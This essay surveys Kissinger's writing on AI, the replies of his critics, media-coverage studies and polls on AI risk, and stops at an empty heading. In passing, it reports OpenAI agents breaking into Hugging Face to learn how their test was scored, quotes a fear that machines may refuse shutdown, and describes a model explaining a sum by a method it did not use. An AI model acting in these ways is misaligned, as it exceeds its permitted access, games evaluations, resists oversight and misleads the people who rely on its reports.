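Kissinger kept writing about AI until his death in November 2023, nearly always with Schmidt. In 2019 they published *The Metamorphosis* in The Atlantic with Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at MIT. The three wrote that attempts to halt AI "would cede the future" to people with more courage, and that everyone else should accept that AI would be everywhere and ask how it would change them. Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* quotes the article at length.

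In 2018 Kissinger had used AlphaZero to show how quickly AI might outpace human thought. In 2019 he and his co-authors wrote about it more hopefully, asking what reality the program had explored when it found a new way to play chess, and whether AI might enlarge the reality that people know. They still worried that children might grow up learning mainly from digital companions. They also thought people might come to feel emotions towards AI that it could not return.

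The same three authors wrote *The Age of AI* (2021). Nye (2021), in a review, read the book as warning that AI would challenge the primacy of human reason, the theme of the 2018 essay. TIME headlined its interview about the book "Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade: Stopping Dangerous AI". The three had already rejected the idea of halting AI, which a reader of that headline could easily have missed. When an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations asked Kissinger whether AI was mainly a force for good or a cause for worry, he replied, "It's both."

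By then Kissinger was talking much more about war. He remembered the university seminars of the 1950s where academics worked out the concepts behind nuclear arms control, and said that nothing similar existed for AI. He saw two reasons why controlling AI would be harder. Nuclear weapons were large and countable, whereas AI is much less visible. And a country that warns its rival about a dangerous use of AI may give it the idea. He still thought the United States and China had to talk, because a conflict between them could destroy civilisation. Schmidt's first priority was to prevent systems that would start a war automatically on a mistaken warning, before any person had time to decide. He noted that Kissinger's generation had developed its nuclear doctrines only after Hiroshima, and hoped that the discussion about AI would come before a disaster.

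ChatGPT prompted Kissinger to return to the Enlightenment in an essay he published with Schmidt and Huttenlocher in February 2023. *The New Human-Machine World* (Berkowitz, 2023) quotes a passage from it that contains the best statement of his original idea. They wrote that knowledge and understanding advanced together in Enlightenment science, because scientists made mysteries explicable as they solved them, whereas AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". This argument is more precise than anything in the 2018 essay, and it does not require machines that choose their own objectives. They also expected AI and human reason together to be a more powerful means of discovery than reason alone, while Kissinger's 2018 essay was mostly about what people stood to lose.

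That May, when he turned 100, he told CBS that he was trying to do for AI what he had done for nuclear weapons, "to call attention to the importance of the impact of this evolution" (quoted in Fortune (2023)). He said the speed of AI would cause problems in a crisis. According to Fortune, he told The Economist that the United States and China were the greatest dangers to peace if their hostility led to a military confrontation. The Nixon Foundation reports that at 100 he was trying to get the two countries to begin talks on limiting AI weapons. He also published on AI with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, according to a notice for the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Kissinger and the Future of AI ft. Eric Schmidt*.

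His last book, *Genesis* (2024), written with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, appeared after his death. It deals with how people should handle a technology that exceeds human intelligence, keep a balance of power and preserve their values. In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, Schmidt recalls that the authors felt "fundamentally optimistic" about what AI could do to advance science and reduce inequality.

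It is hard to know how much of this optimism was Kissinger's, since Schmidt, who had run Google, had been more cheerful about AI from the start. The turn to arms control is easier to attribute to Kissinger. In 2018 he had hoped that a commission of eminent thinkers would find a philosophy for AI. By 2023 he was pursuing talks between two rival governments. He had apologised for his lack of technical competence in AI, but he had long experience of such talks.

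## Replies to Kissinger, from close argument to insult

Kissinger had admitted that he knew little about the technology, and some of his critics thought he should therefore not have written about it. A business lecturer and a blogger disputed his claims about AI, and a philosopher disputed his account of the Enlightenment. Others wrote mostly about his record in Chile and Cambodia, but even the rudest of them made a serious argument.

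### Success at games

Timothy Carone taught information technology at the University of Notre Dame's business school. In *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI*, Carone (2018) accused Kissinger of a "conflation error", treating success at games as a sign of similar success elsewhere. The rules of chess never change, so a manual from a hundred years ago is still useful. Carone asked readers of Scientific American's blog network to imagine chess with one set of rules in Chicago on Tuesdays and another in Moscow on Thursdays, or a Swedish version in which players could decide what a piece does after the game had started.

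He thought most business was like this, because regulations, demand and technology keep changing. Nobody can write down all the rules for settling insurance claims, or even for supplying shops with bubblegum. A company can only train a system on huge amounts of data and hope it works, and finding out may take a year or more.

This is a fair criticism of Kissinger's reasoning. He described how AlphaZero had mastered chess in a few hours and then asked where AI would be in five years, but success at chess was a poor guide to AI's general progress. His hunch still proved more accurate than Carone's caution, because five years after the essay people were using ChatGPT to write letters and computer programs.

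This objection is now out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Freelance projects have no fixed rules, so AI's success extends well beyond games.

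Carone's practical warning still applies, since the model fell short on nearly three in five projects. He also came closer than Kissinger to describing how such models would be built. Unlike AlphaZero, they learn first from vast amounts of human writing.

Carone was less careful about what Kissinger feared. He grouped Kissinger with people who proclaim "existential threats", but Kissinger had written that AI was more likely to misunderstand its instructions than to turn on its creators. The description better fits Kissinger's remarks in May 2023, when, according to Fortune, he said that "we may well wind up destroying ourselves" and that machines might soon be able to "refuse to be shut off".

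### Calculators and lazy minds

Greg Fish was ruder in *henry kissinger’s misplaced warnings about artificial intelligence*, published in World of Weird Things. He compared the essay to a padded term paper by someone who had looked at a few Wikipedia articles. Along with the jokes, he made two arguments.

The first is that neural networks are "fancy calculators" for well-defined tasks and no step towards AGI. Fish compared neural networks to rocket engines and AGI to warp drives, because engineers know how to improve a rocket but nobody knows whether a warp drive is possible. This claim now looks wrong, because the models that now complete freelance projects are neural networks. Even if they still fall short of AGI, the networks of 2018 were a step towards it.

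Fish also argued that computers do not make people stupid. He called Kissinger's remarks about internet users "Luddite condescension", and pointed out that people believed what suited them long before social media, as the history of tabloids and propaganda shows. As evidence that people remain in control, he cited doctors who had tested an IBM system for advising on cancer treatment and found many flaws in it.

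The doctors could find the flaws in IBM's system because they were better at cancer medicine than it was. The example therefore doesn't address Kissinger's worries about cases where the machine is better than the people checking it, or about what happens to those people's skill once they stop practising.

Some experts shared this worry. For Axios' *Will AI make us dumb?* (2018), a reporter asked roughly half a dozen people from different fields about the essay. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington, who studies how people interact with computers, feared that "human abilities may atrophy". Darrin McMahon, a historian at Dartmouth College, guessed that people would get dumber in some ways while processing far more information. But Andrew Ng thought AI was still just a tool, like Google or a calculator. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber said people should simply not rely on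 such systems blindly.

Shieber's advice is sensible, but it gets harder to follow as the systems improve. A person who has checked a machine's work a hundred times and found nothing wrong has less reason to check again. None of the people Axios quoted offered measurements, so their disagreement in 2018 rested on guesses.

### Driverless cars within a decade

Kissinger's one dated prediction was that driverless cars were "likely to be prevalent on roads within a decade", meaning by 2028.

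The journalist Doug Henwood rejected Kissinger's claims about AI in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, an article for The Nation (Henwood, 2021). He wrote that he had followed AI for a couple of decades and had always heard that a vast payoff was coming soon. He thought driving was much harder than chess or Go. His evidence included a CNN reporter who let a Tesla drive him along a crowded avenue in Brooklyn and had to stop it from steering into an oncoming UPS truck.

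Less than five years later, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

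"Prevalent" is still too strong. Half a million rides a week is very little in a country where people make hundreds of millions of car journeys a day, and the rides are concentrated in a few cities. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. A newly closed lane is a good example of what Carone meant by rules that change. Kissinger's forecast looks likely to come true in some cities but not in most places, which is still far better than Musk's forecast at SXSW.

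Carone was too optimistic himself. In July 2018 he wrote that people were already building self-driving cars "far better than most human drivers", though one of Uber's had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, a few months earlier.

### Who sets the objectives

Kissinger's clearest mistake was to write that AI "establishes its own objectives". DeepMind gave AlphaGo the objective of winning, and the program could not choose a different one. Kissinger more or less conceded this when he wrote that AI was likely to win "any game assigned to it", since whoever assigns the game also sets the objective.

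Kissinger dropped the claim the following year. In The Atlantic's *The Metamorphosis*, he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals". The sentence comes one paragraph after they cite the 2018 essay, but they do not say that they are correcting it. Schmidt later revived the idea. According to Henwood, he predicted in December 2021 that computers would increasingly set their own agenda over the next 15 years.

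A defender could say that Kissinger meant the smaller objectives a system adopts while pursuing the one it was given. Nobody told AlphaZero, for example, to sacrifice pieces early for a better position. In 2019, Kissinger and his co-authors gave another example, driverless cars that sometimes inched forward at red lights like impatient drivers, although nothing in the driving rules their makers had given them suggested it.

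This reading is generous to Kissinger, who wrote that automation deals with means and AI "deals with ends". But it describes something real, and the evidence for it has grown. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face sought information about how their test was scored. Nobody had asked them to do this, but the information was useful for their assigned task.

### Decisions without reasons

Kissinger's critics mostly shared his third worry, that AI may be unable to explain its conclusions. Carone noted that after the crash in Tempe, the car could supply data about its operation but could not explain why it had hit the pedestrian. He thought researchers were only beginning to understand how such systems reached decisions outside games.

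Unlike the car, today's chatbots will explain anything at length, but their explanations may not be true. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. They could follow only part of what the model computed, and only on fairly short tasks, but they had found the kind of gap between a decision and its stated reason that worried Kissinger. They had also shown that people could look for the real reason without relying on the model's own explanation.

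Kissinger had asked whether AlphaGo's moves were beyond the human brain or whether people could learn them. A 2023 study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave a partial answer for chess. The researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network that were missing from human games and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on similar positions. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that people can learn some of the ideas that at first look incomprehensible.

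Mathematics is even more encouraging. Anthropic says its newest models completed a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A computer can check every line of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But most government decisions don't come with a proof. An official with an hour to decide whether to believe an AI's warning of an attack can't wait for researchers to trace the model's internal steps, and the researchers' methods are still imperfect anyway. Kissinger's worry has weakened for games and mathematics, but it is about as strong as ever for the decisions he knew best.

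### Yuk Hui and the Enlightenment that has not ended

All these replies take Kissinger's history of the Enlightenment for granted. McMahon, who has written books about the period, told Axios that the Enlightenment had elevated "instrumental reason", the kind that calculates profit and loss. Computers excel at this, so on his account AI is well suited to at least part of it. "This can tell us how to live," he said. "But something else has to tell us what to live for."

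The philosopher Yuk Hui, who first studied computing, went much further. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, an essay for the art and theory journal e-flux, Hui (2019) writes that "Kissinger is wrong" and that the Enlightenment is still going on.

Eighteenth-century Enlightenment writers such as Voltaire held that reason is the same everywhere and should replace superstition and inherited authority. An early opponent, the German pastor Johann Gottfried von Herder, who had studied under Kant, accused Voltaire of fitting other cultures too eagerly into general schemes. Herder argued that each people has experiences and values that no such scheme can capture. Two centuries later the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas defended the ideals of the Enlightenment and called modernity an "unfinished project". Hui begins by asking how an unfinished project can end, and whether Kissinger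 has joined the Enlightenment's enemies.

Hui argues that Kissinger left out the political side of the Enlightenment. European ships, maps and weapons carried it around the world, and its supposedly universal values came with colonial rule. Modern technology has continued to spread it, because a country that adopts railways, factories and computers also adopts much of the way of thinking behind them, even if nobody there has read Enlightenment philosophy. Hui says this puts every society on one "global axis of time", where people judge how advanced a society is by how far it has followed Europe's route. Enthusiasts place superintelligence at the end of that route. Hui therefore sees AI as what the Enlightenment has been leading to, and thinks Kissinger was wrong to see it as the Enlightenment's end.

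Hui also suspects that Kissinger was mourning the West's loss of its technological lead. Kissinger's honours thesis at Harvard was partly about Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*. Spengler complained in 1931 that the "white" peoples had foolishly given away their technical knowledge, and cited Japan's victory over Russia in 1904–5 as the result. Hui sees the same anxiety in Kissinger's essay, in which Kissinger laments the end of Western reason and then warns that other countries have made AI a national project. Hui's reading is clever and may be partly right, but a student thesis is thin evidence for Kissinger's motives at nearly 95.

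Kissinger could answer that Hui has changed the subject. Kant summed up the Enlightenment in 1784 with the motto "Have courage to use your own understanding!" By that definition, people who accept conclusions they can't follow have given up part of the Enlightenment, even if their machines grew out of eighteenth-century science. Soon after declaring Kissinger wrong, Hui himself writes that technology "has ended or accomplished the Enlightenment" and created the need for a new guiding philosophy, which is close to what Kissinger concluded.

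Hui's complaint that Kissinger never specified "which history and which philosophy" AI developers should learn is harder to answer, because Kissinger asked only for AI to be related to "humanistic traditions". Hui proposes what he calls technodiversity. He thinks different cultures have had different ideas about what technology is for and how it fits into the cosmos, and that people could draw on these ideas to develop it in several directions. He rejects both speeding up and slowing down technology, and points out that acceleration can also mean a change of direction.

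Hui doesn't describe what an AI system built on these lines would do differently. As he explains, such a system is also unlikely to appear, because any country that slowed down to try something else would lose its competitive edge. By 2026 American and Chinese companies were building much the same kind of model and comparing them on many of the same tests. That fits his picture of a single axis of time fairly well, and there is little sign of the alternative. His essay ends by treating Kissinger's claim as an invitation to think further.

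### Boing Boing on the war criminal

In May 2018 Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and digital rights campaigner, replied to Kissinger in a Boing Boing article, *War criminal Henry Kissinger*. The rest of the headline puts "AI is the end of the Enlightenment" in quotation marks, but that sentence does not appear in Kissinger's essay.

Doctorow's first paragraph lists Pinochet's coup in Chile, Pakistan's massacres in what became Bangladesh, and the secret bombing of Indochina before mentioning that Kissinger is worried about AI. Doctorow then calls Kissinger a "living fossil" and one of the last of a generation that included Pol Pot and Stalin. He also wrongly says Kissinger expects robots to "become our overlords", a scenario Kissinger's essay had set aside.

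The list of crimes is relevant to what Kissinger wanted done, though not to whether AlphaZero is explicable. Doctorow writes that Kissinger's doctrine put the cleverest people in secret rooms to decide who would live and die. That history gives readers some reason to be wary when Kissinger ends his essay by asking for a commission of eminent thinkers. The secret bombing also weakens the contrast Kissinger drew between human and machine decisions, because the people who ordered it could have explained their decision but hid it instead.

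Doctorow mainly argued that companies had worsened the real and well-known problem of opaque models. American laws against computer intrusion and breaking digital locks let them threaten anyone who tried to examine their algorithms, and the biggest companies had little competition to restrain them. He concluded in Boing Boing that Kissinger, like many executives, had "mistaken a metaphor about corporate dominance for a prediction about machine dominance".

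Doctorow had explained the metaphor three years earlier in *Skynet Ascendant* (2015), with Hawking and Musk as his examples. He argued that popular science fiction records what people fear at the time, and that people who fear Skynet are really afraid of corporations. In his account, a corporation outlives its members, runs on a "code" of accounting rules and regulations, and has to side with investors whenever it can make money by making workers or customers miserable. He called people its "gut-flora", since it needs them in general but can replace any one of them, and feels nothing about them. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had made a related argument a few months before the Boing Boing post.

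Doctorow's comparison is good, although American law gives directors more freedom to be decent than he acknowledges. But the comparison doesn't show that the fear of machines is mistaken. If a set of rules can harm people without malice, even when people carry out every step, that is a reason to take Bostrom's paperclip maker more seriously.

The diagnosis also fits Musk better than Kissinger, who worried more about understanding than about domination. Kissinger did pay some attention to corporate power. In 2021 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that tech companies tend "towards monopoly" and that this had to be limited. He argued that no country would accept another country's monopoly over a major technology, so his concern was rival states rather than the customers and workers Doctorow had in mind.

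Doctorow's charge that Kissinger "architected" the weakening of antitrust law is the least convincing part of the post. Kissinger left office in 1977, and in 2015 Doctorow had blamed the turn towards investors on leaders such as Reagan, Thatcher, Pinochet and Mulroney. Kissinger's part in Pinochet's coup connects him to one of those leaders but has nothing to do with American competition policy.

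Doctorow sharpened his argument in a 2026 Salon interview, *AI doomerism is misplaced*. He described AI as a $1.4 trillion financial bubble that depends on a promise to replace workers. He said the most dangerous use of AI in war so far was as an "accountability sink", something to blame for a decision that a person wanted to make anyway. He said a coin-operated fortune teller would serve the same purpose if people believed it knew things that humans couldn't.

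Kissinger had imagined a leader who wants the reasons for a machine's decision and can't get them, while Doctorow describes one who is glad not to have any. This problem can arise without advanced AI, and better explanations wouldn't fix it. Doctorow wants courts to try anyone who bombs a hospital, whether or not software chose the target. He is less convincing when he tells Salon that, for customers like the Pentagon, AI is what people use when they don't care whether a job is done well. That is hard to reconcile with a model that matches or beats professionals on two-fifths of real freelance projects.

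### The Nation on Kissinger and Schmidt

In his article about the 2021 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, Henwood introduced the speakers as "former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and former Theranos board member Henry Kissinger". Theranos was a blood-testing company whose technology did not work. The jibe is more relevant than Cambodia because it concerns Kissinger's judgement of technical claims, but Henwood doesn't pursue it.

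His scepticism about the technology was badly timed. He endorsed a comparison of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to "an old typewriter" eleven months before the company released ChatGPT. He was right that the demonstrations made GPT-3 look better than it was. The Guardian had published an article that editors assembled from the best parts of eight GPT-3 attempts.

Henwood's political argument has lasted better. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had written that once AI outperforms people at a task, not using it may come to seem "perverse or even negligent". Henwood objected that they were presenting a choice as a fact of nature, and suggested that if computers were going somewhere people didn't like, "maybe don't let them go there". He also noted that Schmidt still owned about 1% of Google's stock. Kissinger would have replied that a country which held back would lose to one that did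 not, and competition since then has mostly supported him. But that is a reason for the competitors to hold talks, which Kissinger also wanted, rather than to give up the choice.

At the event, Marc Rotenberg, who had complained in a review that the book's enthusiasm overwhelmed Kissinger's earlier scepticism, asked how AI might strengthen democratic principles. Kissinger said the question had to be studied, "but I don't yet know how to approach it". Schmidt moved on to Europe's fondness for regulation. Henwood was somewhat pleased to hear this the day after Chile elected a socialist president. He wanted to ask Kissinger about the election, but only Council members could ask questions.

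## How much of the news coverage was alarmed

Hawking's interview, Musk's demon remark and the Facebook chatbots became famous because they were alarming, so they are a poor guide to what newspapers usually published about AI. Several research teams counted what appeared in large samples of the coverage and found more hope than fear, along with a great many articles about products. Fear of losing control of AI made up a small but growing part of the coverage.

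### Thirty years of The New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) provides the most detailed count over a long period. Horvitz had publicly doubted that people would lose control of AI, but he and Ethan Fast, of Stanford, had other people rate the coverage. They collected the more than 3 million articles that The New York Times published between January 1986 and mid-2016, and picked out the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 in all. Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. They also ticked any hopes or fears it contained from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and loss of control.

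Optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones over the thirty years. From late 2009 the newspaper wrote far more about AI, and the number of both kinds of article rose. Fast and Horvitz were unsure why, but they noted that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and the newspaper's front-page story about Asilomar.

The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. The newspaper's subject keywords most closely associated with AI also changed. They included "space weapons" in the late 1980s and "doomsday", "driverless vehicles" and "e-learning" in 2010–2015.

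The tripling is less certain than the finding about optimism. It depends on 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year, so the figure for the 1980s presumably comes from a handful of articles. Fast and Horvitz also counted a mention even if only one of the three workers had marked it. They had tested this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, and found that 81% of the labels were right. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed all the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. If the workers were equally accurate about loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. Those mistakes would inflate the total, but they would create a trend only if the workers were more likely to see a takeover in recent articles, perhaps because those articles named Musk.

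A tick also shows only that an article mentioned the fear. One of Fast and Horvitz's examples is the 2009 article about the largely sceptical Asilomar panel. An article written to reassure readers about killer machines could have received the same label.

Relying on one newspaper is also a problem. Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts that mentioned artificial intelligence between 2010 and 2015. Concern about loss of control became more common there too, which gives some support to the recent trend but none to the comparison with the 1980s. Their data also stops before Musk's quarrel with Zuckerberg, the chatbot scare and Kissinger's essay.

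Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal studied a longer period, from 1956 to 2018. They wanted to test whether hostile journalism and pictures from *Terminator* were to blame for the public's worries, as some AI researchers believed. They ran news coverage through Google's sentiment-analysis software, which scores how positive or negative a text's language is, and the results did not support the claim that the coverage was negative. Software applies the same standard to every article, but ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture optimism about the future, which is why Fast and Horvitz had used human raters. A sad article about a disease that AI might cure could score as negative, and an excited one about machines taking over could score as positive.

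### Running shoes and sex robots

The Reuters Institute's *An industry-led debate* (2018) examines 760 articles that six mainstream British outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. The institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, set out the main results in *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, and the products ranged from running shoes to sex robots. A third were based on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government.

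J. Scott Brennen, the lead author, thought journalists were passing on companies' claims and seldom asking whether AI was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve, so his complaint was almost the opposite of Zachary Lipton's about an epidemic of misinformation. When outlets took up political themes, those on the right tended to focus on economics and geopolitics, and those on the left on discrimination and privacy.

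Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, or about 90 of them, which suggests that a regular reader would have come across his name often. But the figure does not separate stories about his companies from stories about his warnings.

American coverage was more evenly balanced. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five large newspapers for articles mentioning artificial intelligence between January 2009 and September 2018. They drew a random sample of 399 articles, in proportion to how much each newspaper had published each year, and trained three graduate students to record the topics, risks and benefits in them. Benefits appeared in 52.9% of the articles and risks in 47.6%. A second breakdown in the same paper gives closer totals of 195 and 188 articles.

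Business was the main topic of 143 articles. Threats were the main topic of 34, or 8.5%. The risks that came up most often were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and privacy. The students also scored how specific each article was, and found that journalists wrote fairly concretely about misuse and unemployment but vaguely about a threat to human existence. This is partly because reporters could interview people who had lost jobs to machines, but in 2018 there were no examples of an AI takeover to report on.

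These results look gloomier than Fast and Horvitz's, although about two-thirds of the articles Chuan and colleagues found also came from The New York Times. One reason is that the two teams measured different things. An article that praises self-driving cars and spends a paragraph on unemployed lorry drivers is optimistic overall, but it contains both a benefit and a risk. The other reason is that more than four-fifths of the American sample dates from 2016 or later, and the tone had probably worsened since Fast and Horvitz stopped counting. The number of negative articles grew as the coverage did, especially in 2018. The share of articles that dealt with ethics rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018, and the share that dealt with threats reached its highest level.

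### Why it felt like a wave of doom

Growth in the volume of coverage can explain much of the impression of alarm. Chuan and colleagues' sample contains 10 articles from 2014 and 142 from the first eight and a half months of 2018. Because they sampled in proportion, the newspapers' total AI coverage must have grown about as much. If threats had been the main topic of 8.5% of articles in both years, readers would still have had about fourteen times as many such articles in 2018, while more than nine in ten articles were about something else. The share about threats also grew, so the real increase was probably bigger.

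The counts also weight every article equally, so an item about running shoes counts as much as the BBC's story about Hawking, although readers would not give them equal weight. Yearly averages also smooth out short bursts of coverage. Anyone who looked at the news in the first week of December 2014, or on the last weekend of July 2017, saw many alarmed stories within a few days.

The counts may also understate how alarming the news looked to people who read little more than the headlines. Fast and Horvitz had workers rate paragraphs, and Chuan and colleagues studied whole articles, so neither team reported on headlines separately. A coder could reasonably have called the BBC's article about Hawking mixed, but someone who read only the headline would have seen only the threat.

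Some articles about AI were alarmist, and a few had a *Terminator* picture at the top, but they were less typical than many AI researchers thought. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, many computer scientists complained in private that the coverage was relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Researchers had a further reason to notice the worst examples, because these were about their own work.

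*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Sanguinetti and Palomo used an "AI anxiety index" to compare newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They found more coverage and a more negative tone after the launch. This finding is about the years after 2022, and it would be useful to have the same index for 2014.

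### What the public thought

Favourable coverage did not make for a relaxed public. In Britain, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, report on an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the population. Two of the three worked at the Leverhulme Centre that Hawking had opened in 2016, and the third worked at the BBC. They showed people who had heard of AI eight ideas about what it might do, four meant as hopes and four as fears, and asked about each. These are the four that the most people had heard of:

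| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become "more powerful than us" | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the armed forces with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |

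Nearly half of respondents were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than humans, and 30% thought this likely, compared with 16% who thought it unlikely. People were somewhat more worried about being replaced. "More powerful than us" is a loose phrase, and a respondent could have taken it to mean anything from Bostrom's paperclip maker to a computer that is unbeatable at chess.

When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, and 36 wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". Less educated and lower-paid people were less likely than others to have heard the idea that computers might become more powerful than people (39% against 47%). This surprised Cave and colleagues because tabloids often illustrated even harmless AI stories with the *Terminator* robot. Tabloid coverage may therefore not explain why people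 described AI this way.

The best American survey of the period took place in June 2018, a month after Kissinger's essay. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran it for the Center for the Governance of AI, part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults. Of these, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, and 82% thought that robots or AI needed careful management. They rated surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy as the most important problems and the most likely to affect people within ten years. These are much closer to the specific concerns in newspapers than to Hawking's warnings.

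Zhang and Dafoe then asked about machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical person. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, reports that 34% of Americans expected such machines, if they ever existed, to harm humanity on balance. That includes 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. About 26% expected the machines to do good. According to AI Impacts, another 21% were neutral and 18% did not know. So about one American in eight expected something like what the doomsday headlines described. AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2016 were more hopeful on balance.

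The same survey casts doubt on the claim by Pinker and others that mainly men worry about superhuman AI. Only 25% of women supported developing it, compared with 39% of men. In a small test of whether alarming messages work, some respondents read about AI's threat to humanity before Zhang and Dafoe asked them about military spending on AI and cooperation with China. The message did not change their answers.

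### The polls of 2026

Eight years later the figures look much higher. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article on the website Our World in Data, reports a September 2026 poll that asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In that poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned, a total of 73%.

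The 12% and 73% figures come from different questions, so they don't show that fear of extinction rose from one to the other. Zhang and Dafoe made people choose the one outcome they expected. The new question asked whether they were concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, and a person who thinks extinction very unlikely can sensibly say yes to that. Someone who expected AI to do more good than harm, but worried a little about extinction, would have been outside the 12% in 2018 and inside the 73% in 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Brian O'Neill comments that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about extinction.

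Other polls show how much the answers depend on wording. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Logically, this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI, since AI is a technology. Naming AI probably brings to mind a danger that the general question does not, though the two pollsters also recruit people differently.

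The share is lower again when people are asked how likely extinction is. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. This is the closest comparison to the 12% from 2018, and it suggests a real increase, although the samples and answer options differ. Only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, so most of those who thought extinction was likely were more concerned about other issues.

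Following one question over several years is a safer way to see a trend. The Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In 2021, 37% were more concerned, and in 2022, 38% were. The figure jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. The question does not mention extinction, and Pew worded it slightly differently in 2021. Still, the jump came five years or more after the headlines about Hawking, Musk and the chatbots, and within a year of ChatGPT's release.

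## Why prominent people reacted so strongly

In Pew's surveys, public concern about AI jumped only in 2023, so the famous people who warned about it between 2014 and 2018 were probably not just repeating public opinion. A sociologist, a science-fiction writer, an anthropologist and others have tried to explain why these people were so worried. Comparing the main cases makes the explanations easier to judge.

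| Speaker | Field | What prompted the warning | What they feared | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | Years of work on human extinction | A superintelligent machine with slightly wrong goals | An early start on safety research |
| Stephen Hawking | Physics | A film, then a reporter's question | Machines that redesign themselves and leave people behind | More research |
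| Elon Musk | Cars and rockets | Bostrom's book and an investment in DeepMind | AI that nobody controls, or that one company controls | Government oversight |
| Bill Gates | Software | Questions on Reddit | Superintelligence, a few decades away | Nothing specific |
| Henry Kissinger | History and diplomacy | A lecture about a Go program | Machines whose conclusions nobody can follow | A presidential commission |
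| Yuval Noah Harari | History | Advances in machine learning, AlphaZero among them | Obedient machines in the hands of dictators | Rules on who owns data |

None of the six had a background in building AI, and most of them asked for very little compared with what they feared. Three of the best-known warnings, from Hawking, Musk and Gates, were answers to other people's questions. Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I* quotes the three men in a row, ending with Gates's remark that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", which makes the quotes sound like a joint statement. Famous people who weren't asked about AI, or who had nothing alarming to say, rarely made headlines, so the list probably makes prominent people as a group look more worried than they were.

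The prominent people who raised the alarm feared different things, so an explanation of Musk's reaction may not apply to Kissinger's. Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and Gates worried about machines that people could not control, Kissinger about machines that people could not understand, and Harari about machines that would obey the wrong people.

Explaining why somebody holds a belief also doesn't show that the belief is false. If a man buys a smoke alarm because his brother-in-law sells them, his reason has no bearing on whether his house will catch fire. Similarly, if someone fears AI for a discreditable reason, that doesn't make AI safe. At most, it makes that person's fear poor evidence of danger.

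### Real progress and a good argument

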